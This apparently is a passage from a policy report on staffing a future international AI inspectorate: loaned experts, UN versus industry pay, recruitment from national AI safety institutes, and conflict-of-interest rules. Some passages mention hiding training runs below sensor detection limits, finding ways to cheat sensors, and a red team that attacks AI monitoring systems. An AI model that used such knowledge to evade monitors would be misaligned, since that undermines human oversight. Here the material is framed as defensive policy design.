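UN contracts alone would not have prevented the alleged spying. An inspector on the UN payroll can still pass on a secret, and some of the alleged spying depended on equipment and on arrangements with intelligence agencies. A panel that the Security Council set up in 1999 under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim therefore separately recommended that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors, apart from the discussion needed to clarify it.

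In December 1999, Security Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter bars from taking instructions from governments, and to come from as many parts of the world as possible. UNMOVIC could afford to pay them because it received a small share of the revenue from Iraq's supervised oil sales.

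UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, used the years of waiting to train people for a roster, so he could send inspectors quickly when Iraq readmitted them in November 2002. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in Iraq, that they reported only to the UN, and that the roster would soon contain about 350 experts. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March. They reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes, and American teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

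This is weak evidence that UN contracts make inspectors more accurate, because Iraq had far less to hide in 2002 than in 1991. It is better evidence that an inspectorate can do without seconded inspectors if it has its own income and time to train. UNSCOM had neither at the start. An AI inspectorate set up in a hurry after an accident or crisis would be under the same pressure to take whomever governments offered. Its founders could reduce that pressure by training a roster of inspectors beforehand and agreeing on a contract that puts every inspector on the body's payroll for as long as they inspect.

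### Why the UN restricted donated staff

Governments also lent staff to UN headquarters in New York. UN peacekeeping grew rapidly in the early 1990s, and the department that ran it came to rely on more than a hundred military officers paid by their own governments. Most came from richer countries. Developing countries objected that wealthy members were buying influence and taking posts that should have been filled by open competition.

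The General Assembly agreed, and its resolution 51/243 of September 1997 allows the Secretary-General to accept such "gratis personnel" in only two situations. The UN may borrow someone for a very specialised task if it lacks the expertise, or for urgent temporary help with a new or expanded mandate until the Assembly decides on funding. In both cases, the loan must be for a limited and specified period. The restrictions do not cover Junior Professional Officers, who come under a separate, older arrangement. The restrictions also do not bind the IAEA, which is an independent organisation.

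The loaned officers had left by early 1999. Later that year the Security Council created large new missions in Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone. In 2000 a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, found that headquarters had 32 military officers to plan for and guide 27,000 troops. The end of the loans was only one reason for the shortage, but governments had withdrawn donated staff without paying for enough permanent ones.

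An interim AI body would meet both of the Assembly's conditions on the day it opened, because its mandate would be new and its work very specialised. Its founders could therefore copy the 1997 rule word for word and still fill half the office with borrowed staff. To prevent this, they would need to add a numerical limit and a deadline to the rule, and approve the money for permanent posts at the same time.

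### Terms for an AI body

Much depends on what the contract says. The table compares the present IAEA and US rules with terms that would suit an AI inspectorate:

| Question | IAEA and US practice | Proposed term for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The donor funds the IAEA, which pays type A experts | The lender pays for the whole term in advance; the body pays the expert |
| Who instructs? | The IAEA alone | The body alone; the lender does not appraise the expert during the loan |
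| What goes home? | A work plan and quarterly task reports, sent to Brookhaven | Task reports from the body, which all member states can read |
| What work is barred? | Acting as an inspector, supervising, making decisions | The same, plus site selection and any case involving the lender's country |
| How long? | Two years at first; up to five (US) or seven (IAEA) | Three years, with no extension |
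| What happens afterwards? | No promise of the old job in the US rules | A written right to return at the same grade |

A single, non-renewable term of three years would remove the donor's veto over extensions. The body would lose some good people earlier than it wished, but they could still apply for its ordinary posts in open competition. Those who were appointed would leave their old employer permanently.

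If every member state could read the task reports, none would have to guess what the lender was learning. The reports should cover what the expert worked on and whether the work was finished, but leave out site names, inspection results and the limits of the body's instruments.

The most sensitive knowledge an expert takes home may not appear in any of these reports. Suppose a government lends a workload analyst who helps test power sensors and learns that they cannot detect a training run that uses less than a tenth of a data centre's chips. Without revealing any state's secrets, she could tell her government how large a run it could hide. The IAEA presents the skills that experts bring home as a benefit of lending them, and generally they are. An AI body could keep most of this benefit by letting borrowed experts build tools while its own staff set the detection thresholds and choose which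 sensors to use at each site. It should also retest its thresholds after each loan ends.

The bar on cases from the lender's own country should be defined broadly. An American expert should not assess a data centre in Malaysia if an American company operates it, because her government has an interest in the result. The bar would rarely exclude an expert from a country with no large AI companies, which is one reason to prefer borrowing from such countries.

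### Which institutions could lend people

Governments have built up a small supply of suitable experts since 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes. Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among others, now have similar bodies. Staff at these institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, which is close to what the inspectorate's model evaluators would do. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is among the largest, with more than 100 technical staff.

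So far these institutes have mostly contributed to joint projects. Several have tested the same models together to compare methods. The British institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Britain and the United States also agreed in April 2024 to explore staff exchanges between their institutes. This work is useful practice in cooperating across borders, but most of it took place among friendly governments, and none of it required anyone to judge whether another state had broken an agreement. No institute is publicly known to have lent staff to make such judgments.

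Some of the institutions best qualified to lend experts would also arouse the most suspicion. The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, is charged with assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and has published critical evaluations of Chinese models. China would be very unlikely to accept an evaluator on loan from it. The British institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also has relevant experts, but Washington would probably object to them for similar reasons.

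National laboratories could supply workload analysts, who need to know what a big computing job looks like in scheduling logs and power readings. Engineers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore in the United States know this from running some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Brookhaven office already has contacts at the national laboratories for IAEA vacancies and could probably circulate vacancies at an AI inspectorate too. But Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, so other states might prefer engineers from civilian supercomputing centres in Finland, Italy, Japan or Switzerland.

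Every loan also leaves the lending institute with fewer staff. Two people are less than 2 per cent of the British institute's technical staff, but a tenth of the staff at an institute that employs 20. Small institutes may refuse to lend anyone for three years, particularly since they compete with companies for the same people. The body could offer them shorter projects on methods, which would not involve confidential data and which staff could do partly from home.

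### How many loans are too many

No single percentage of borrowed staff is safe, because the risk depends on where they work. Consider the 18 workload analysts in the illustrative body with 120 posts, and suppose that two analysts check every finding. If *s* of the *n* analysts are on loan and managers pick pairs at random, the chance that both members of a pair are on loan is

*s*(*s* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

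The table shows how quickly this chance grows. The last column covers the case where the largest lender supplies half of the borrowed analysts and recalls them all in a dispute.

| Analysts on loan, out of 18 | Pairs with nobody from the body's own staff | Analysts left after the recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 16 |
| 8 | 18% | 14 |
| 12 | 43% | 12 |

Managers can avoid pairing two borrowed analysts by putting one of the body's own analysts in each pair. But if 12 of the 18 analysts are on loan, the other six can form only six such pairs, leaving six borrowed analysts with nothing to do. A recall is harder to guard against. Losing two analysts would be an inconvenience, but losing six at once would delay checks at a third of the sites, possibly during the dispute that made the checks urgent.

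Once the treaty is in force, a reasonable ceiling on borrowed experts would be about one in five of the workload analysts and model evaluators, or six of those 30 posts, with no more than two from any country. None should serve as inspectors, declarations analysts or information-security staff, who see the most sensitive information about every state. Borrowed staff would then hold at most 5 per cent of the 120 posts.

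The ceiling on borrowed staff could be higher before the treaty takes effect, when there are no confidential declarations to protect and no findings to dispute. By month 24 the body would have 18 specialists in hardware, workloads and model evaluation. Up to nine of them, or 16 per cent of its 56 staff, could be on loan to help build its tools, because such specialists would be easier to borrow for a project than to hire.

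The higher ceiling on borrowed experts should end on a fixed date. If it ended only when the treaty took effect, a long delay like the CTBTO's would leave the body with borrowed specialists for decades. The founders could end it at month 36, whether or not enough states had ratified, and budget from the start for the permanent posts that would replace the extra loans. They should also require each borrowed expert to spend the last six months of the loan working alongside a permanent staff member who can maintain the tool afterward.

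## Recruiting machine-learning and hardware experts from industry

Staff on loan from governments would fill at most six of the illustrative body's 30 posts for workload analysts and model evaluators. The body would have to hire at least 24 more itself, along with 14 hardware-security inspectors. Most of the candidates work for companies that pay more than any international organisation, by a margin that varies with the specialism.

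### What the UN pays

Professional pay in the UN common system starts with a base salary that is the same worldwide. From January 2026, a new P-4, the grade of a senior inspector, has a gross salary of $109,324 a year, according to the *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* from the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates common-system pay. The employing organisation deducts an internal tax, called staff assessment, of 17 per cent on the first $50,000, 24 per cent on the next $50,000 and 30 per cent on the remaining $9,324, which leaves $86,027.

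Post adjustment then raises the net salary to reflect the local cost of living. *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026* (Pagan, 2026) gives a multiplier of 48.1 for the Netherlands, which adds 48.1 per cent to net salary. A new P-4 in The Hague therefore receives about $127,400 a year before pension and insurance contributions. The table applies the January multipliers to four grades.

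| Grade | The Hague, first step | The Hague, top regular step | Vienna, first step | Geneva, first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-3 | $105,600 | $136,400 | $109,200 | $133,300 |
| P-4 | $127,400 | $160,700 | $131,700 | $160,700 |
| P-5 | $152,800 | $187,300 | $157,900 | $192,700 |
| D-1 | $174,700 | $215,200 | $180,600 | $220,300 |

OPCW staff normally pay no national income tax on their salaries, according to UNjobnet's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. They also get 30 days' leave and help with childcare, school fees and moving costs. The United States taxes its citizens' earnings from international organisations, and the UN reimburses its American staff for that tax. An AI body would need to do the same, because many of its best candidates would be American.

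### What companies pay

AI companies pay their specialists partly in shares. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would direct its work on dangerous AI abilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. It advertised research scientist jobs that year at roughly $300,000 to $440,000 plus shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that share-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, though a few very large packages probably raised that average. Chip engineers earn less. In 2025 Nvidia advertised base salaries of about $184,000 to $357,000 for experienced hardware engineers.

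A share grant typically vests in instalments over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. By the time she can sell, the shares may be worth far more than anyone expected. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026. Even if later share issues had halved the gain for early employees, $50,000 of shares granted at the beginning of 2023 would be worth more than $5 million at that valuation.

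### A four-year comparison

A hypothetical machine-learning engineer in San Francisco earns $350,000 a year. Two years ago her company granted her $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, so $1 million has yet to vest. If she stays, she can expect a second grant of the same size when the first ends. In this example, taxes take 40 per cent of her salary and half the value of her shares, and the share price doesn't change. The AI body offers her a P-4 post in The Hague, where her salary would rise by one step each year.

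| After-tax income over four years | Stays at the company | Joins the AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $840,000 | $526,000 |
| Shares still to vest from the first grant | $500,000 | – |
| Shares from the second grant | $500,000 | – |
| Total | $1,840,000 | $526,000 |

She would give up about $1.3 million, or 71 per cent of her income. If the shares from her first grant tripled in value, the gap would grow to $2.3 million. If all her shares became worthless, she would still earn $314,000 more at the company.

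Of the shares she would lose, she could keep only the first $500,000 by waiting two years. The body could ask candidates when their shares vest and offer start dates to match. This would cost nothing, and an interim body has time to do it because it would be recruiting long before the treaty took effect.

The gap is much smaller for a chip-security engineer who earns $250,000 plus $100,000 in shares a year. Under the same tax assumptions, she would take home $800,000 over four years, $274,000 more than at the AI body. A modest allowance could close that gap, but governments are unlikely to accept a pay rise large enough to match what a leading AI researcher can earn.

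### How Britain recruited its AI specialists

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff without matching company pay. In September 2026 it advertised for researchers and engineers to attack the monitoring systems that AI companies use to catch harmful behaviour by their own models. The pay ran from £65,000 to £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team*. At each level, a large part of the money is a "technical allowance" on top of a base salary:

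| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles the pay a public research body would otherwise offer. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, advertised a two-year security research post at £45,505 to £51,465, close to the base salary at level 4. The AI Security Institute pays its 28.97 per cent pension contribution on the base salary only, so the allowance does not increase its pension costs.

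The top salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance, or $119,000 at the May exchange rate. That is slightly less than a new P-4 would receive in The Hague, so UN pay is already high enough to attract some good people, at least if the work appeals to them.

Grading rules may be a bigger obstacle than the pay scale, because international organisations grade staff largely by years of experience. In 2025 the OPCW asked for a master's degree and two years' experience for a P-2 post, and the IAEA expects at least five years from a cost-free expert at P-3. A 25-year-old would probably start at P-2, on about $83,000 in The Hague, regardless of ability. By contrast, the AI Security Institute is "deliberately open on seniority" and requires neither a computer science degree nor a published paper. According to The Indian Express, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American,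 leads the institute's red team, the group that tries to break through AI models' safeguards.

An AI inspectorate could pay skilled younger engineers more without changing the UN pay scale. Its hiring panels could accept a demanding work sample, such as finding a hidden training run in real logs, in place of some of the required years of experience. Otherwise, the inspectorate would pay a mid-career engineer with outdated skills more than a younger one who can do the job.

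The AI Security Institute also attracts people by offering access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and the chance to publish. It says it has £66 million a year and priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. An inspectorate without similar access to models and computing power would find it harder to recruit the same people on the same pay.

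In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, formerly the institute's senior AI risk adviser, says that rigid promotion structures still frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts who are new to Britain out of classified discussions. Name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' identities to prevent bias, can also make rare technical talent harder to recognise. To speed up hiring, the institute piloted "Class Approvals", which keep the usual interview and oversight standards.

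The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed a good deal. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, but by September Henry de Zoete held the post. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) criticised de Zoete on behalf of a parliamentary committee, which had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. Later that month, Jade Leung, until then the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. These changes do not show how many ordinary researchers leave.

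Critics also point out that the institute has no regulatory power and doesn't learn how companies train their models. An inspectorate with treaty rights could offer recruits more authority, which might persuade some to join.

### The American and European experience

Higher pay would not solve every recruitment problem, as the US government's testing centre shows. In 2026 the centre was renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Other staff have also left, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

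CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave no money for computing. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to hire someone.

Political control may also put candidates off. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report from October. Associated Press sources said staff had been asked to report there informally. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear political staff could alter or suppress its findings. A researcher with other offers might hesitate to join for that reason. An AI inspectorate should protect its head from dismissal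 except for stated reasons, partly because good candidates will ask about this protection.

The European Commission's AI Office has recruited more people, but on much more rigid terms. It had over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists as well as technical experts. It hires many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who are subject to the EU's six-year limit and start at roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month before allowances. They pay EU tax instead of national income tax, much as UN staff pay staff assessment.

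The Commission invited technology specialists to apply for the AI Office in March 2024 and expected them to start in the autumn, about half a year later. Candidates had to be EU citizens. Members of the European Parliament have complained that the office has too few technical experts. An AI body that took six months to recruit and paid on an ordinary official scale would probably attract the same complaint.

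In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Participating companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards, which makes a short government contract easier to accept. The programme drew criticism because the same administration had closed or cut existing government technology teams earlier in 2025. The 1,000 recruits are only a target, and it is not yet clear how many good engineers will join or stay.

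An inspectorate would need to be very careful in copying the promise of later employment, because its staff would be judging the companies that had promised to hire them.

### Terms an AI body could offer

The table lists the main options with illustrative yearly costs, assuming every recruit is a new P-4 in The Hague. The 44 posts are for the workload analysts, model evaluators and hardware-security inspectors.

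| Option | Who would have to approve it | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment incentive, 25% of net base salary, 44 posts | Head of the secretariat, under common-system rules | $0.9 million |
| Technical allowance, 60% of take-home pay, 44 posts | Governing council | $3.4 million |
| Separate scale at twice UN pay, 44 posts | Member states, in the staff regulations | $5.6 million |
| Leave from an employer | The employer and the body's ethics officer | Very little |
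| Panel of 20 experts, 20 days each at $1,500 a day | Head of the secretariat | $0.6 million |
| Computing cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents | Governing council and the host state | $7.8 million over four years of use, before electricity |
| Technical office near San Francisco, 15 people | Governing council and the US government | $0.4 million in higher pay, plus premises |
| Two extra recruiters at P-3 | Governing council, in the budget | $0.2 million |

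Common-system rules already allow a small bonus. In 2015 the UN General Assembly approved a recruitment incentive of up to 25 per cent of net base salary for each year of an appointment, for specialists whom an organisation cannot otherwise attract. At the maximum rate, a P-4 would receive about $89,000 over four years. This is a third of the illustrative chip-security engineer's loss, but 7 per cent of the machine-learning engineer's.

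A technical allowance like the British one would do much more. At 60 per cent of take-home pay, it would be worth about $316,000 over four years, which would close the gap for the chip-security engineer but leave the machine-learning engineer a million dollars short. The body should therefore decide which jobs need an allowance to compete and which depend on people willing to accept a large loss of income, instead of raising every specialist's pay by the same amount.

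An allowance would cause some resentment. A hardware-security inspector and a data-centre inspector could do equally hard work at the same site in the same week, yet one would earn 60 per cent more. Governments with few AI specialists might also object that most of the extra money would go to citizens of rich countries. The body could limit both complaints by tying the allowance to a published list of posts and reviewing it every two years against the number of qualified applicants. If 40 good engineers applied for four posts, the allowance could fall for later recruits.

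A completely separate pay scale is also possible. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own salaries and compare them with pay in other markets, including the private sector. Doubling UN pay for the 44 specialists would cost less than a useful computing cluster, so cost is probably not the main objection. The larger difficulty is that governments would have to defend the higher pay at home, where their own AI specialists earn less. A separate scale would also complicate pensions, because only organisations in the UN common system can join the UN pension fund.

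### Pensions for people who leave early

Pensions affect recruitment more than they seem to, because many specialists would serve for only a few years. OPCW staff used to save in a provident fund, an individual savings account that they kept when they left. According to UNjobnet, the OPCW paid in twice as much as the employee. The organisation has since moved to the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund, which pays a pension for life and lets staff keep their pension rights when they move between member organisations.

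The older arrangement, a provident fund, can be much better for someone who leaves after four years. Under the UN pension fund's rules, the employee contributes 7.9 per cent of a notional salary and the employer 15.8 per cent. The ICSC sets that notional salary well above net pay, at about $200,000 for a P-4 in the first few steps. Over four years, the employee would contribute around $63,000 and the organisation $126,000. But an employee with less than five years in the fund has no right to a pension and gets back only her own contributions with interest. With the same contributions to a provident fund, she would leave with about $190,000 plus any investment returns.

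The UN fund suits a lawyer who plans to move from the AI body to another UN organisation, or an analyst who expects to stay for ten years, but an engineer who wants to return to industry would be better off with a provident fund. If the body joined the UN fund, it should offer engineers five-year appointments where possible, or pay those who leave earlier a lump sum to replace the lost contribution. Paying ten people a year $126,000 each would cost about $1.3 million annually. The UN General Assembly has to approve any new member of the UN fund, so an interim body would need a provident fund at first anyway.

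### Leave, part-time work and working conditions

A company could hold an engineer's job open for four years and pause the vesting of her shares until she returned. The machine-learning engineer in the example would then keep $500,000 after tax, provided the share price held. This would help her more than the technical allowance and cost the body nothing. However, she would have a large financial interest in a company she might have to inspect, so the body's conflict-of-interest rules may require it to refuse the arrangement.

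Part-time panels could recruit experts who would never leave a well-paid job. A panel of 20 experts, each working 20 days a year, would supply 400 days of work, about as much as two full-time staff. Members could review a new method for estimating computing use or look for ways to cheat a sensor. They could not join weekly inspections, and members from companies should not see other companies' data. The panel would be most useful for telling the permanent staff when their methods were out of date.

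Access to computing helps with recruiting, and workload analysts and model evaluators need chips for their tests. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, more than the yearly take-home pay of the whole 120-person body. Many members could offer time on a national supercomputer instead, but its operators might see what the inspectors were testing. The body could use borrowed machines to develop methods and keep a smaller cluster of its own for confidential cases.

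Many researchers also want to publish, because that is how other employers learn what they can do. A total ban on publishing would make four years at the inspectorate look like a gap in their careers. The inspectorate could let staff publish general methods after a review of no more than 30 days, while withholding site data, inspection results and, above all, the detection limits of its sensors.

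Remote work suits some of these jobs. The British institute allows hybrid work and occasional work from abroad, and a software engineer in an AI body could write tools from almost anywhere. Workload analysts would have to read a state's confidential logs on secure premises, which could be in more than one city. The IAEA's safeguards department, for example, has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo. A new P-4 in San Francisco would receive about $152,000 with that city's post adjustment, roughly $24,600 more than in The Hague.

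A San Francisco office would also help foreign engineers who have settled in the United States. A Chinese or Indian citizen with permanent residence there could lose that status during a long absence, and so might refuse even a well-paid post in Europe. But if the body opened a technical office only in the United States, China would suspect that American intelligence agencies were watching it. A second office in Asia would make the arrangement easier to accept, at extra cost.

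### Hiring before a company does

Hiring speed matters most for candidates who already have other offers. The AI Security Institute lists up to six hiring stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders. A post with so much access justifies a thorough process, and it need not take long if the same panel meets every week. International organisations, however, often advertise one post at a time and assemble a new panel for each.

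An AI body could advertise continuously for its three scarcest specialisms. A candidate might do the work sample in week two, have two interviews in week four and receive a conditional offer in week six. Security vetting could then begin and continue during the roughly three months she needed to leave her employer and move. If vetting took longer, she could start with training and tools that use no confidential data. The offer would have to state plainly that the body could withdraw it if she failed vetting, and some people won't resign from a good job on those terms. A small payment to candidates who were refused clearance through no fault of their own would reduce the risk.

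Hiring quickly doesn't make up for a weak field of candidates. In May 2026 the OPCW reopened its vacancy for a director of verification to widen the pool, although the three-year post paid about $15,952 a month after staff assessment, according to *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. The notice doesn't explain why the first round produced too few candidates, but short contracts and the seven-year tenure limit probably deter some potential applicants.

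### Who would come anyway

The strongest evidence that experts will accept lower pay is that some already have. Many of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express, and some call their time there a government "tour of duty". Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive".

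These people joined a national institute in central London with direct access to the prime minister. Some wanted to protect their own country, and others may have expected to return to industry with a better reputation. An international body in The Hague or Vienna might appeal to different people, or to fewer. Most researchers would also find its weekly inspections of cables and serial numbers less interesting than breaking into the newest model.

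In July 2026, a group of AI company employees also expressed public concern about the speed of AI development by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". This suggests that some people with the right skills care about the problem an inspectorate would address. But joining the inspectorate would be a much larger commitment than signing a letter, and could mean giving up a million dollars and moving a family. A signatory may also think she can do more good inside her company, or may want action from her own government and distrust international organisations.

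Suppose 1,000 people sign such a letter, 5 per cent of them apply to the inspectorate, and one applicant in five is suitable and accepts an offer. The inspectorate would gain ten specialists, filling less than a quarter of the 44 posts. If only 1 per cent applied, it would gain two. Because companies would keep hiring its staff, it would also need about eight new evaluators and workload analysts every year, even after the letter's publicity had faded.

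The founders could measure willingness better by asking about a specific job. A confidential survey could give the salary, city, start date and contract length and ask whether the person would apply. The founders could also invite people to take the four-hour work sample before the body had any posts to fill, because someone who spends an evening on it is more likely to join than someone who only answers the survey. The results would show which condition put people off, so that the founders didn't pay for an allowance when the real problem was the move to Europe.

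A company under inspection could argue that an inspector who had publicly called for slower AI development wanted to find a violation. The inspectorate should not exclude people for such views, because it would lose many of its most willing candidates. It could instead pair them with colleagues from other backgrounds and make sure that a second analyst can reproduce every finding.

### Competition from auditors

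Even experts who want to leave AI companies to work on safety will have choices other than an inspectorate. New state laws in the United States are creating demand for independent auditors to check AI companies' claims about their own safety, and federal demand may follow. In October, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and vice chair of the White House's AI task force, suggested that outside auditors could report security findings to company boards while officials kept the power to verify them, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

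Audit firms would look for much the same people as the inspectorate. If eight large developers each needed six technical auditors, the total would be 48, more than the illustrative body's 44 specialists. An audit firm can pay whatever the market requires and pass the cost on to its clients. It can also let engineers stay in San Francisco and hire them before any treaty exists.

National institutes will need more staff as well. On 1 December, Britain's prime minister offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that Britain's cooperation agreement with Australia already provides for staff exchanges. An international body that hired ten of the institute's technical staff would take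 up to a tenth of the people available for this work.

Over several years, however, audit firms could enlarge the supply of inspectors. A researcher who has built models may not know how to question a manager, keep evidence in order or write a finding that survives a challenge, but two years of audits would teach her all three. The body could recruit former auditors in its second and third rounds of hiring and publish its training course for audit firms to use. It would still have to compete with those firms in the first round, so it should advertise its hardest-to-fill posts in the first year instead of waiting for the ratification that releases most of its budget.

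## Preventing conflicts of interest among experts from industry

An engineer who leaves an AI company at 30 to become an inspector may want to return to it, or join its main rival, at 35. She joins the inspectorate with shares, friends and confidential knowledge from her old job, and her next employer may be a company she has inspected. The rules of the older verification secretariats cover only some of these conflicts of interest.

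### Shares and secrets at hiring

The machine-learning engineer in the four-year pay comparison would hold about $500,000 in vested shares after tax if she had kept them all. If she helped find a serious violation at her old company and its share price fell by a quarter, she would lose $125,000, about a year's take-home pay at the inspectorate.

OPCW staff may not hold a financial interest in a business that their position would let them favour, and they must disclose any such interest when they deal with that business. But the disclosure rule exempts ordinary shareholdings unless they give substantial control. It would exempt the engineer's shares, which would be less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent of a company worth $900 billion. The exemption does little harm at a large chemical company, whose value hardly depends on one inspection of one plant. It could do more harm at an AI developer,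 because the developer's value could depend on a single training run.

US federal law is much stricter. Officials commit a crime if they take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. The regulations exempt small holdings, and the limit for publicly traded shares has long been $15,000.

An engineer who owns shares in her old company has a reason to favor it and to find fault with its competitors, so keeping her away from that company would not be enough. The inspectorate should bar its technical staff from owning shares in any company it inspects or in the main chip suppliers, while allowing diversified funds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps a list of companies whose shares many of its employees may not own.

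A recruit's shares can be difficult to sell if the company is private. In 2024 OpenAI told staff it would try to let them sell shares about once a year, and it excluded former employees who worked for competitors, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars*. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner, doesn't help much because the recruit knows what she put in and the trustee can't sell the shares either. The treaty could require companies to buy back a recruit's shares at the most recent sale price within 90 days. Until the sale, she could work on training and tools, but not on any company's case.

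The inspectorate should also read the exit agreement of any inspector hired from an AI company. Until May 2024, OpenAI in effect required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. It then released most of them from the promise, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. An inspector bound by such a promise could not safely sign a report criticising her former employer, so that employer should waive it in writing before she starts.

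Unvested shares are simpler, because an expert normally loses them when she resigns. If the company paused vesting so that she could keep them, her wealth would depend on its share price, so the inspectorate should refuse this arrangement for anyone who works on company cases. A fixed cash payment before she starts would be less harmful, although she might still feel grateful to the company. US ethics rules normally keep a new official out of cases involving a former employer for one year, or two if the employer made an exceptional payment of more than $10,000.

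An inspector recruited from an AI company still owes her old company confidentiality. She can use her general skill at spotting a disguised training job, but she shouldn't describe the company's unreleased models to her new colleagues. If the inspectorate needs that information, it should request it from the company under the treaty. Otherwise companies would have good reason to accuse every recruit of leaking confidential information.

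Industry experts' confidentiality duties need an exception for evidence of a violation. US trade-secret law protects people who report a suspected violation of the law in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. It does not cover reports to an international inspectorate, so the treaty would have to extend the protection to them.

### Recusal and reporting during service

An engineer hired from industry should not work on any case involving her former employer for her first two years. The American one-year minimum seems short for someone who may have spent five years working with the people she would be judging. She should never assess a system she helped to build, because she could have to find fault with her own work.

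Recusal can be workable even when many evaluators come from the same company. If a company's former employees make up a share *s* of the evaluators, the others can do all the work on that company as long as that work is no more than 1 − *s* of the total. For example, if five of the 12 model evaluators in the illustrative body come from a company that accounts for 40 per cent of the work, the other seven can cover it because they supply 58 per cent of the body's evaluation time.

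The calculation assumes that any evaluator can replace any other, which is often untrue. When a company designs its own chips, most of the people who understand them may have worked there. The inspectorate could let a recused specialist answer colleagues' written questions about how the chips work. The specialist would rely on documents the company has supplied and would not see the case file. Each team should also include people from at least two professional backgrounds. The computer system should block recused staff from the case files and record who opens them.

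OPCW staff must report attempts to compromise their loyalty. This duty probably doesn't cover a message from a former manager saying "call me when you've finished over there", although such a message could also compromise their loyalty. The CTBTO has separate staff rules on conflicts of interest and outside activities. An AI inspectorate's conflict-of-interest rule should explicitly mention job offers. Its staff should have three working days to report any conversation about future work with a company under inspection, including conversations they start themselves. Senior US officials have the same deadline for reporting job negotiations once they begin.

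### Looking for work before the contract ends

A tenure limit makes conflicts of interest from job-seeking harder to manage because it fixes when inspectors must look for their next job. An inspector who resigns can finish a sensitive case before she contacts any employer, but one who reaches a seven-year limit has to search while she is still working. Companies can also work out her last day from her start date.

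In the illustrative body, about four of the 40 inspectors and two of the 30 analysts and evaluators would reach the tenure limit each year. Most other departures in these jobs would be resignations, so abolishing the limit would not remove the problem. The limit also prevents any company from spending 20 years cultivating the same inspector.

US law treats an official who is negotiating for a job as if the prospective employer's financial interests were her own, so she has to stay out of its cases. An AI inspectorate should adopt the same rule, but an inspector negotiating with four of the largest companies would then be barred from much of the inspectorate's work. The inspectorate could plan for this by assigning no company cases to staff in their last six months before the tenure limit. They could spend that time training newcomers and handing over files, which the inspectorate needs them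 to do anyway.

This would not stop an inspector from going easy on a company two years earlier in the hope of a job. A second analyst who can reproduce her findings is some protection. The ethics officer could also check whether inspectors who later joined a company had reported problems there less often than their colleagues had. With only a few departures a year, it would take a long time to distinguish a pattern from chance.

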